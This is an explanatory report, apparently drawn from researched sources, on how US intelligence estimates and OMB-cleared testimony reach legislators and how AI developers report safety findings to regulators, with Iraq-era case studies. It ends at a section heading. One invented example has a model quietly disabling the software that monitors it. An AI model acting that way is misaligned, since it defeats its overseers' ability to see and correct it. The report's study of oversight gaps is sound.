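# How Official Assessments Reach Legislators and How AI Companies Report Safety Findings to Regulators

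## What are official estimates and company safety findings, and who relies on them?

An official estimate, or assessment, is a government office's written judgement on an uncertain matter, such as how far a foreign weapons programme has come, what a law will cost, or what an AI model can do. A company safety finding is a developer's own result about the dangers of its product. Legislators and regulators act on both but can seldom redo the work themselves, so they rely on whoever produced the estimate or finding and on everyone who handled it before it reached them.

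On 1 October 2002, US intelligence agencies gave Congress an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had requested about four weeks earlier. Later that month, Congress voted to authorise a war. AI companies also report their findings to officials. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, explains that a company that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office before it puts a new model on the market. The report must cover how the company assessed and reduced the risks, so a test of whether the model can help someone attack a power grid would be directly relevant. Several agencies had argued over the Iraq estimate before the Senate committee received it, whereas the AI Office receives a company's account of its own work.

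### From an intelligence agency to a committee

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), led by a director whom the President appoints, oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its National Intelligence Council (NIC) brings together senior analysts and outside experts to write the agencies' joint assessments. The most formal of these is the National Intelligence Estimate, the type of document Congress received on Iraq.

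The path of a National Intelligence Estimate from request to delivery is fairly well documented, especially in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, and the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 Harvard memo. Someone senior, usually in the executive branch but occasionally in Congress, requests an estimate. An officer of the National Intelligence Council writes terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafters and the timetable. Analysts from the agencies write a draft, and the council criticises it. Representatives of the agencies then go through the text line by line and attach a level of confidence to each key judgement. Once the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence have approved the estimate, it goes to the President, senior officials and the two congressional intelligence committees.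 The process normally takes several months and sometimes more than a year, but the agencies completed the Iraq estimate in less than a month.

Many people can change an estimate's text during drafting, but fewer can stop it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive Number 207* (2008) makes the NIC's chairman and vice chairman responsible for approving everything the council produces, and it treats the conclusions of a finished estimate as the director's official position. An agency that disagrees may get its own view printed in the estimate as a recorded dissent, but it has no absolute right to one. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the National Security Act, estimates include alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate".

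### Coordination and clearance

During coordination, other agencies review the substance of an estimate line by line, and they agree, ask for changes or dissent. An agency's stated agreement is called its concurrence. Clearance is permission from a higher office to send a document or testimony to the legislature. Coordination concerns whether the estimate is right, but an official can refuse clearance for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

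The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's staff, prepares the budget and, for most of the executive branch, reviews and clears what agencies tell Congress about bills and money. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* points to a possible tension between the duties Congress gave OMB by statute and the role it may also play as an agent for the President's policy preferences.

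OMB's *Circular No. A-19* (1979) requires an agency to submit any draft bill, report on a pending bill or testimony about one to OMB before sending it outside the executive branch. OMB asks the other agencies concerned for their views and then advises the agency how the text relates to the President's programme. The agency may not send a draft bill that conflicts with that programme. In a report on a pending bill, it may keep its view if it includes OMB's contrary advice in full.

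OMB's director, Russell Vought, described the same process to agency heads in a March 2025 memorandum, *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, but emphasized agreement. He called for an administration that "speaks with one voice". OMB settles any issues in testimony and letters before agencies send them, including whether they fit administration policy. The memorandum is a summary and does not repeal the circular, so an agency's right to keep an unwelcome view presumably survives, whether or not agencies use it often.

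OMB's title for the process contains both words, so the confusion is understandable. OMB consults other agencies to reach a single position on a bill, but the NIC's process can produce a document with two or three positions, each attributed to the agency that holds it.

A separate rule covers budget matters. OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025) requires agencies to submit budget-related testimony, written answers to congressional questions and many of the studies Congress has demanded to OMB for clearance, normally at least five working days ahead. Witnesses must give "frank and complete answers" to all questions but avoid volunteering personal opinions inconsistent with the President's programme. A legislator who asks the right question may therefore learn something a witness would not have volunteered. As the two rules are worded, an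 intelligence estimate does not need OMB clearance if it recommends no legislation and has no bearing on the budget.

A document can pass one kind of review without the other. Every agency may concur in an estimate that is never released because nobody will clear it. Or a department head may clear testimony that rests on an uncoordinated estimate, meaning one office's judgement that the other agencies concerned have not reviewed. Uncoordinated estimates are not improper in themselves, but they can mislead a reader who takes one office's view for the view of all the agencies. The NIC's officers write personal assessments for the President's daily briefing, and ODNI requires them to explain where they differ from the other agencies.

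The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own auditor, can report to Congress without asking OMB because the circular exempts legislative branch agencies. The agencies' replies to GAO, however, go through OMB. Each agency's budget justification to Congress must list the public GAO recommendations that have been open for a year or more, and OMB clears the justification before Congress receives it.

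### From a company's test to a regulator

No one with a rival interest reviews a company's safety report before the company releases it. The developer's own staff test the frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. (California's law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training.) They may test it both before and after adding safeguards. Pre-mitigation results indicate what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards, while post-mitigation results are closer to what an ordinary customer will experience. A regulator who receives only the post-mitigation results may underestimate how dangerous the model is.

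Managers and lawyers then decide what goes into which document. The company may also invite outsiders to test, on terms it sets. An outside tester with continuing access inside the company is called an embedded evaluator. Developers can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026).

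The result goes to different bodies in different places. In Europe it goes to the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The code's signatories must run their risk-management process whenever they face a major deployment decision, such as a release or a significant update, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

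In California, the people who rely on company safety findings include the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new frontier model. Developers send two other kinds of findings to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency, through a confidential portal. One is the report of a critical safety incident, the legal term for an event a developer must report, such as loss of control over a model or, in California, a theft of a model that leads to death, injury or a larger catastrophe. The other is a periodic summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, which is the developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public has it.

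Cal OES has a right to a summary of a company's assessment, and the company writes that summary. In the documents it publishes, a developer may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A court would have to decide whether a true but partial summary counts as misleading.

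The US federal government relies on developers' consent to test AI models through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The British government's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests frontier models and has about eight times CAISI's funding of $10 million a year, according to Associated Press figures.

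### Where the two routes meet

What companies tell a government office can reach legislators when the office uses it to write its own assessment. California law, for example, requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor a report every year from 1 January 2027 on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES must anonymize and combine the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

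Suppose an engineer finds that a model has been quietly switching off the software that monitors it. Her managers decide whether this meets the legal definition of an incident. If they think it does, the company has 15 days to send Cal OES a short description. Staff there review it and add it to the others. Months later, a legislator reads how many incidents of a certain type developers reported, but not which company or model was involved. If the managers decide the definition doesn't apply, the incident is left out, and the legislator can't tell from the total that it is missing.

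Under the California Legislature's act, Cal OES or the Attorney General "may" also send individual incident reports to legislators, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) wrote that these reports, which the public cannot get through records requests, would go to legislators and the governor, perhaps with trade secrets removed, but the act does not require this. The act also contains no instruction to send legislators the summaries on internal deployment.

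For Congress, the two routes connect more loosely, through CAISI. Its staff can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets them, and OMB must clear their testimony if a committee invites them to testify on a bill. The leadership of the two routes has also become more closely connected. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, now also leads the President's Super Intelligence Force, and two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's informal reporting line had recently come to include the White House.

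### Four ways to mislead a recipient

On either route, four things can happen to a finding that leave its reader with a false picture. The examples are invented.

- The sender skips review: a missile office gives a committee its own forecast on the eve of a vote, and no other agency has seen it.
- Someone withholds the finding: a ministry learns that a new dam may crack and keeps the study until parliament has approved the money.
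- Someone alters it: an official changes "likely" to "possible" in a testing centre's report on a model's hacking skills.
- Someone selects from a larger set: a developer runs twenty tests for help with biological weapons and reports the seventeen with comforting results.

The developer in the last example is practising selective disclosure, which means passing on some findings and withholding others so that the recipient is misled even if each statement is true. This is probably the hardest of the four to detect. A committee can ask who else has reviewed a forecast, an altered report usually has an earlier draft, and the people who worked on a buried study know that it exists. But a regulator who receives seventeen accurate results will find no errors in them, and would have to know that there were twenty to notice that any were missing.

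Readers of an estimate can get a partial picture even when no one intends it. In late 1990, US intelligence analysts concluded that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. According to an account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, several senators, including the chairmen of the Intelligence and Armed Services Committees, voted against authorising the war largely because of these assessments. The ground war was over in days. A former staff member complained that the Intelligence Committee had never received information about the American side, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft. Providing that information was not the analysts' job, because intelligence estimates deal with foreign developments and do not directly compare US forces with foreign ones.

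An estimate can pass review by other agencies and reach legislators and still be wrong. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was coordinated among the agencies and delivered to the committee that had asked for it, and the agencies were known to disagree about one central piece of evidence, a set of aluminium tubes. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* records that in 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found most of the estimate's major key judgements overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. The committee put much of the blame on groupthink, which review by other agencies does little to correct when their analysts start from the same assumption.

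## How are official estimates reviewed across agencies before legislators see them?

When President George W. Bush asked Congress in mid-September 2002 for authority to use force against Iraq, there was no National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Senator Dianne Feinstein wrote to the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the intelligence agencies, that she considered an estimate vital to the decision. The agencies finished one in less than three weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It went through the usual stages of review, but several of its main judgements were wrong.

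### From terms of reference to delivery

Before drafting begins, an officer of the National Intelligence Council (NIC) writes the terms of reference and the agencies comment on them. The requester may still not get an answer to every question. According to the Congressional Research Service, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked in 2002 about Iraq's weapons programmes, the state of its armed forces, how an American attack on Iraq would affect its neighbours, and how Saddam Hussein would likely respond to such an attack. The document they received dealt mainly with the weapons.

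The officer then chooses a lead drafter, usually an analyst from one of the agencies. The draft seldom contains new research. In 2004, a group of intelligence officials reviewed the Iraq work for the Director of Central Intelligence. They found that the analysts who draft an estimate usually also wrote the earlier papers it draws on, and that most of the work is compiling past judgements and debating points of disagreement.

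Agency experts comment on the draft before the line-by-line meeting. Each representative at the meeting speaks for an agency, so the meeting is partly a negotiation over wording. John McLaughlin, who ran the process as deputy head of the CIA, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that these negotiations water judgements down. Other officials told the staff that the meetings bring disagreements into the open. Both probably happen, depending on whether the agencies settle a dispute with vaguer language or print both views.

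The CIA's clandestine service checks the draft for unreliable sources. Since the Iraq estimate, the heads of the CIA and several other agencies have also had to submit written assessments of the sources behind the critical judgments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011). The NIC also committed to explaining the reasons for any differences among agencies and displaying them prominently in the Key Judgments, the summary at the front of an estimate.

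The agency heads review the final draft as members of the National Intelligence Board, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, and each formally concurs or declines to concur. The CIA may be absent from this review, because it has reportedly withdrawn from joint assessments. Even the Director of National Intelligence, whose official position the estimate becomes, may privately disagree with it, and a legislator who reads only the estimate would not know. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, wrote in 1987 that William Casey, a former director, had more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with and given policymakers his own view separately.

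Congressional committees other than the two intelligence committees occasionally receive the finished estimate too. The public usually sees at most the declassified Key Judgments. In December 2007, the director's office published the Key Judgments of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Congress had required the estimate by law, but the office apparently did not send Congress the Key Judgments before publishing them.

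According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Senate Intelligence Committee described three rough timetables: up to three weeks for urgent estimates, one to two months for ordinary ones, and longer for slow ones. The Iran estimate took seventeen months.

### The analytic standards

A 2004 law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the quality and objectivity of finished intelligence. ODNI established its analytic standards in 2007. The current version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015, with later amendments), applies to everything the intelligence agencies' analysts produce, including estimates.

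The directive sets five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available intelligence, and it must follow nine rules of analytic method, which ODNI calls tradecraft. Under these rules, analysts should describe how good their sources are, separate reported information from their own assumptions, assess plausible alternative explanations, and say when a judgement differs from an earlier one. They should also tell readers about significant differences between agencies. The directive therefore encourages recording dissent more strongly than the National Security Act, which lets the NIC decide whether to do so.

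Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms, and each term has a fixed range:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
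| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, not how likely the event is. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Because readers easily confuse confidence with likelihood, the directive forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence. However, it does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so two agencies may give the same label to evidence of different quality.

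Each agency must review its own analysis against the standards. ODNI runs a wider programme of reviews and prepares the findings for Congress. An ombuds at ODNI hears complaints about bias or political pressure, although analysts at other agencies must normally use their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds can advise, arbitrate and open an inquiry, but the directive does not give the office power to stop an estimate.

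### What the dissents on Iraq said

None of these standards existed in 2002. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. It also stated that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably" would have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Under Directive 203 that word would mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but the Key Judgments gave no range.

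The nuclear judgement depended heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted them as rotors for centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it. They saw the tubes, along with attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme.

The Department of Energy accepted that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme but assessed that the tubes were probably not part of it. This dissent appeared as one sentence, in parentheses, at the end of a bullet point in the Key Judgments.

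The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) went further, in a separate passage at the end of the Key Judgments. It believed that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons, but did not find a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive programme to get them, and declined to predict when Iraq could have a weapon. INR accepted the Energy experts' view that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and thought it far more likely that they were for artillery rockets. Its other reasons were that Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested the tubes in a way that did not fit the centrifuge theory, and had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret.

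Only INR opposed the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the Energy Department's technical experts had rejected the evidence that INR called "central to the argument". The two dissents were therefore stronger together than either was alone, which a legislator who only counted the agencies opposed to the conclusion would have missed. A presidential commission that later examined the failure warned that vague language in an estimate can hide that a dissenting agency has more expertise than the majority, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

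### What a reader of the summary would have missed

A legislator who read only the Key Judgments would have seen both dissents on the tubes, but INR's objections to the rest of the evidence were on page 84, in an annex. INR wrote there that some of the other equipment was, by all indications, for Iraq's missile programme and that the purpose of the magnet production line was unknown. It added that Iraq's efforts to acquire machine tools and other industrial equipment had begun well before UN inspectors left in 1998 and had no clear link to nuclear weapons. The majority had cited the magnets and machine tools to support its reading of the tubes.

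The same annex contained INR's opinion that claims of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious". Sixty pages earlier, the main text presented Iraq as vigorously trying to buy uranium ore and cited a foreign government's report of a possible deal with Niger for up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium. Neither the claim nor INR's doubt appeared in the Key Judgments. A legislator who read only those pages and later heard the claim in a speech would have had no warning that the State Department's analysts doubted it.

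People who relied on the public version learned even less. On 4 October, three days after the classified estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which the agencies intended partly to satisfy requests from Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in its chapter on the *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, found the two sets of key judgements almost identical in substance. But small differences in wording made the public version sound more certain. The classified text opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes and soon refers the reader to INR's alternative view. The public paper opens with "Iraq has continued" and omits the reference to INR.

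The public could first make this comparison in July 2003, when the White House released excerpts of the classified estimate. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that the earlier version had left out. Most of the estimate stayed secret longer. In June 2004, the CIA answered a request for the full document with 93 pages, only 14 of which contained text, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that seeks the release of government records.

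Before the war, administration officials cited the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme and played down the dissents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Officials who quote an estimate do not have to mention the dissents printed in it. Intelligence from outside the estimate was also in use, since two Pentagon offices had compiled their own material on Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

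### Why coordination did not catch the error

In 2004, the Senate committee concluded that the information available before the war indicated the tubes were for conventional rockets. INR and the Energy Department had therefore been right about them, and coordination had at least put their view in front of Congress. Coordination was much less useful for the judgement on chemical and biological weapons. The Key Judgments contain no dissent from the claim that Iraq possessed them, but experts who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence of an active weapons programme.

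One explanation is that analysts built new assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainty in them, which the Senate committee called layering, according to the Belfer Center. The agencies also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes. An analyst or reviewer who starts from that belief can read a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

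Haste may explain the document's flaws less well than it appears to. Many of the analysts told the committee's staff that the pace had harmed the document, but many also said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions.

The Senate Intelligence Committee eventually checked the agencies' work itself. *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the committee's twelve-month review, in which staff interviewed more than 200 people and received over 30,000 pages of documents. In October 2003, the staff asked for any intelligence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions. The agencies replied that they were working on it and had meanwhile found six more volumes supporting those conclusions. The contradictory material arrived in late November, more than a year after Congress had voted.

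### How OMB clears bills, letters and testimony

In clearance, OMB checks whether an agency's views fit the President's programme. For example, if a Senate committee asks the Commerce Department for its opinion of a pending bill on technology exports, the department drafts a reply under Circular A-19 and sends it to OMB with any specific questions the committee asked. The department should allow at least five working days for clearance, which can take months for a complex bill.

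OMB then sends the draft to the other agencies with an interest in the bill, perhaps State and Defense, and sets a deadline. Each agency replies in what the circular calls a views letter, saying whether it supports, opposes or has no objection to the draft, and why. An agency that wants a change should suggest the wording. OMB may call a meeting to resolve differences or clarify the facts, and it consults the President when it thinks that appropriate. Vought told agency heads in 2025 that officials settle most disagreements over draft bills at staff level.

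Finally, OMB gives the Commerce Department its advice in one of several standard phrases. "Not in accord with the program of the President" means the bill is so objectionable that he would consider a veto. "Not consistent with" the administration's objectives means there are major objections but a less definite veto threat. "No objection" is the usual response to the many agency bills that matter mainly to the agency.

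If OMB still disagrees, it can stop an agency's draft bill, but the agency may send a letter on someone else's bill with OMB's advice included. Under the OMB circular, a witness usually leaves that advice out of testimony unless it would significantly affect the committee's work on the bill or the committee could not get it from a written report. The committee might therefore learn of a disagreement from a letter but not from the hearing.

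The circular does not require OMB to give Congress the other agencies' views letters. If the committee wants the State Department's views on the export bill, it can ask the department for its own report, which also goes through clearance.

It is less clear whether these rules cover testimony that offers no opinion on legislation. The circular defines a report, including testimony, as a written official view on a pending bill, so a purely factual account of a foreign weapons programme seems to fall outside it. But OMB's (2019) summary of the circular for agencies lists written testimony by executive branch officials without mentioning bills, so a cautious department would presumably send all its testimony to OMB. Vought's memorandum also covers informal talking points on a bill and reports to Congress that contain legislative recommendations.

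### Who can speak to Congress without clearance

Circular A-19 allows a few exceptions to the full procedure. If a committee needs an answer before OMB can finish its review, the agency consults OMB informally, and OMB may tell the agency to state in its reply that there was no time to obtain advice. A witness who speaks without a written text should tell the committee what advice OMB gave, or that it gave none. Agencies may also draft a bill at a legislator's request without clearing it, if they state that this does not commit them or the administration to support it. They must tell OMB about the request while they are drafting the bill.

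The circular also exempts any agency that the law requires to send its proposals, reports or testimony to Congress without prior clearance. Section 250 of title 12 of the US Code, *Independence of financial regulatory agencies*, gives a similar freedom to a group of financial regulators that includes the Federal Reserve Board, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. No federal officer or agency may require these regulators to submit their testimony, legislative recommendations or comments on legislation for approval, comment or review before sending them to Congress.

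Under the exemption's one condition, reproduced in FindLaw's *Independence of financial regulatory agencies*, the regulator must include a statement that the views are its own and do not necessarily represent those of the President. Legislators then know whose views they are reading, but no other agency has to have seen them. A regulator can still choose to consult other agencies.

Exemption from clearance may matter less if the President can dismiss the official. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* notes that the Supreme Court struck down a provision allowing the President to remove the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency only for cause. The director can still testify without OMB's permission, but now has a reason to consider how the White House will react.

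### What each procedure guarantees a legislator

| What arrives | If agencies disagree | What the legislator can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| A National Intelligence Estimate | The NIC may print the dissent | The agencies reviewed the substance, and significant disagreements should be visible |
| A draft bill from an agency | OMB tries to reconcile them and can stop the bill | The administration allowed the agency to send it |
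| An agency's letter on a pending bill | OMB tries to reconcile them | OMB gave its advice, and the letter includes any objection |
| Testimony on a pending bill | OMB tries to reconcile them | OMB reviewed the written text, but the witness may not mention its objections |
| A financial regulator's testimony | Other agencies may never see it | The views are the regulator's own |

None of these procedures guarantees that the agencies agree. The absence of a dissent in an estimate suggests that the agency heads concurred, although they may all have relied on the same weak evidence. In cleared testimony, it is little evidence of agreement, because OMB tries to settle disagreements before the witness testifies. A legislator who wants to know whether other agencies view the facts differently will usually have to ask them.

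## What happened when one office's estimate reached legislators without the others' agreement?

Legislators sometimes receive one office's estimate before other agencies have reviewed it, or after they have rejected it. The estimate can come in testimony, a written answer to a committee, or a classified report read aloud. The five cases that follow include one from the Cold War and four since 2002. The lone office was plainly wrong in some of them, and the correct answer is still disputed in others. In the oldest case, the agencies that outvoted the lone office were also badly wrong.

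### The Air Force and the missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many American politicians came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, a difference they called the missile gap. Air Force intelligence often gave higher figures than the other agencies. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the agencies mostly agreed at first but began to diverge around the end of 1959, when they revised the estimate.

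The agencies shared all their evidence, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which Stoertz drafted in 1968. The Air Force's member of the board that approved estimates often put the number of Soviet launchers above the director's figure, and the Army's member often put it below. Both dissented on the record. The Air Force's view therefore went through coordination and was not adopted, but readers could still see it in the estimate.

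The CIA history does not trace how the Air Force's figures reached Congress. The agencies kept their estimates secret, but the administration's critics and defenders both publicly used their general thrust and sometimes specific conclusions. Legislators also heard from senior witnesses. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reports that in early 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators the Soviet Union would be ahead in the early 1960s, perhaps by 3 to 1. He had insisted days earlier that there was no gap.

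Some senators thought the CIA was too optimistic. Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, complained to President Eisenhower in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* that the CIA's estimate "vastly understates Soviet testing to date". That estimate already allowed for 500 operational Soviet missiles in the early 1960s.

In February 1961 Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, dictated a note to prepare the Director of Central Intelligence for briefings in Congress. He wrote that the evidence on missile production and deployment was so fragmentary that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers. The note remained an unpublished draft, so it is unclear whether any legislator heard this warning.

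The estimate of February 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 the agencies put the actual number at 10 to 25, and they later reduced it further. Their agreed projection had been roughly six to twenty times too high, and the Air Force had often projected even more. The Army had dissented in favor of lower numbers and was right about the direction of the error.

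Evidence against the projection was available by April 1960, when a small group with members from the Army, Navy, Air Force and CIA reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. Its chairman briefed the director, according to a history released by the Department of Defense, but the estimate was still largely unchanged at the time of the presidential election that November. Analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union could have missiles for which they had no firm evidence. Air Force generals could go on arguing for the worst case until a satellite mission settled the matter in late 1961, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

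### Feith's office on Iraq and al-Qaida

Douglas Feith, Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from 2001 to 2005, ran an office that advised on defence policy and was not an intelligence agency. In January 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote to him that "we don't seem to be making much progress" on intelligence linking Iraq and al-Qaida, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). That July, an analyst on loan to Feith's office from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote a paper called "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case". Staff then prepared a briefing that described a "mature symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaida. It listed as a "known contact" an alleged meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohammed Atta, who led the 11 September 2001 hijackers.

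Feith's former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, disputes that the work was its own. In *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), the office says that Wolfowitz assigned the work to his own special assistant and two members of Feith's staff, and that Feith never adopted the briefing as his office's view.

The intelligence agencies accepted that Iraq and al-Qaida had been in contact but did not believe the two had worked together on operations. In January 2003 the agencies compared them to "two independent actors trying to exploit each other". A senior DIA analyst checked the 26 points in the July paper and disagreed with more than half. Feith answered in *It was right to ask tough questions about CIA* that CIA analysts had been leaving out reports that conflicted with their theory that a secular regime would not cooperate with jihadists.

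Feith's staff briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in August 2002, and then George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence. Tenet called the presentation useful, but he later told investigators that he had disagreed with it and was trying to end the meeting politely.

On 20 August the staff met the agencies' analysts, who were finishing a report on Iraq and terrorism. The analysts offered to put the staff's disagreements in footnotes, but the staff declined because they thought it improper for a policy office to footnote an intelligence product. They asked for at least 32 changes to the text and got 16, according to *Report of an Inquiry into the Alternative Analysis* (2004) by Carl Levin, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the changes had not altered the overall judgements in the analysts' report.

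In September the staff took the briefing to the White House. They had added two slides that Tenet had not seen, one criticizing the agencies' methods and one on the Prague meeting. He learned about this briefing in February 2004, when Levin raised it at a hearing.

Congress received a written version only after the invasion. Feith testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee in July 2003, and two senators sent him follow-up questions. His reply of 27 October came with a classified annex, titled as a summary of the "Body of Intelligence" on contacts between Iraq and al-Qaida since 1990. A senator could easily have taken this title to mean that the annex gave the intelligence agencies' view, and Levin mentions no notice in the annex that the agencies disagreed.

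The CIA had collected much of the information and had the right to approve its release. Tenet later testified that the CIA had not approved it, but the Defense Department's Inspector General found that both the CIA and Feith's office believed the CIA had approved the material before it went to the committee.

In November 2003 the Weekly Standard magazine published long extracts from the leaked annex. Vice President Dick Cheney later called the article the "best source of information" on the subject. Meanwhile, the CIA reviewed the annex and sent Feith a list of corrections to make before other committees received it. In January 2004 the Defense Department sent the Armed Services Committee the original text with an addendum that supposedly contained the CIA's corrections.

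Levin obtained the CIA's list that September and found that important corrections had not been made. The annex had attributed some of its information to "a well placed source". The CIA wanted that phrase removed because the information had come third-hand through two unidentified intermediaries, and the foreign intelligence service that passed it on had never met the source. Feith's office deleted the phrase but referred readers to another paragraph, which stated that the source had "very close access" to the information. The CIA also objected that a report did not support the claim that Iraqi intelligence knew a militant, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, had entered the country. Feith's office kept the claim and cited a different report, which did not support it either.

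The acting Inspector General, Thomas Gimble, reported in February 2007 after his staff had interviewed 72 people. His findings appear in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report on the Activities* (2008), the record of a hearing that month. He concluded that the work was legal and authorised but "inappropriate", because some of the products did not clearly show that they differed from the agencies' consensus. He told the senators that officials could hold different opinions, but if they did not have those opinions vetted, they should at least tell decision-makers about the differences.

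Gimble also found that Feith had not misled Congress with the revised annex. Feith cited this as proof that Levin's accusation was wrong, but Gimble's brief public answer did not address the corrections Levin had listed. Gimble and Levin could both be right if the omissions were careless. Either way, the senators had an account that the CIA considered inaccurate.

Feith's former office, by then under Eric Edelman, rejected almost everything in the draft report. It argued that no rule defined "inappropriate", that the people briefed obviously knew they were hearing a critique, and that every version was marked as a draft. It also rejected a recommendation that policy offices state the agencies' consensus whenever they disagreed with it, arguing that staff would then have to check every policy paper with the agencies first. The final report made no recommendations, on the ground that relations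 between the Pentagon and the agencies had since improved.

The critics in Feith's office had some positive effect. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that policymakers' questions had improved the CIA's products, and some analysts said they had found information they had overlooked. Gimble understood the resulting adjustments to be minor. The Department of Defense (2004) also pointed out that the committee had found Feith's staff "played by IC [intelligence community] rules" at the August meeting. That finding does not cover the September briefing, which the agencies did not know about.

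The claim about a meeting in Prague was almost certainly wrong. Gimble told senators that the meeting had since been shown not to have happened, and that the Czech service, which first reported it, stopped relying on its source in 2006. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence of a "collaborative operational relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaida.

Lesser forms of contact are more open to argument. The Washington Examiner's *The Levin "Report"* objected that phrases such as "significant relationship" are open to interpretation. Tenet himself had told Congress in October 2002 of "solid reporting of senior level contacts" going back a decade. Senator Carl Levin's office later released documents that cast doubt on another claim of the time, that Iraq had trained al-Qaida members to use poisons and gases.

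Feith sent the annex a year after the vote for war, so it could not have influenced that vote. Levin's larger charge is that the earlier briefings shaped what officials told the public. He showed that their statements were often closer to the briefings than to the agencies' reports, but the similarity alone does not prove that the officials got their claims from the briefings.

### The British dossier of February 2003

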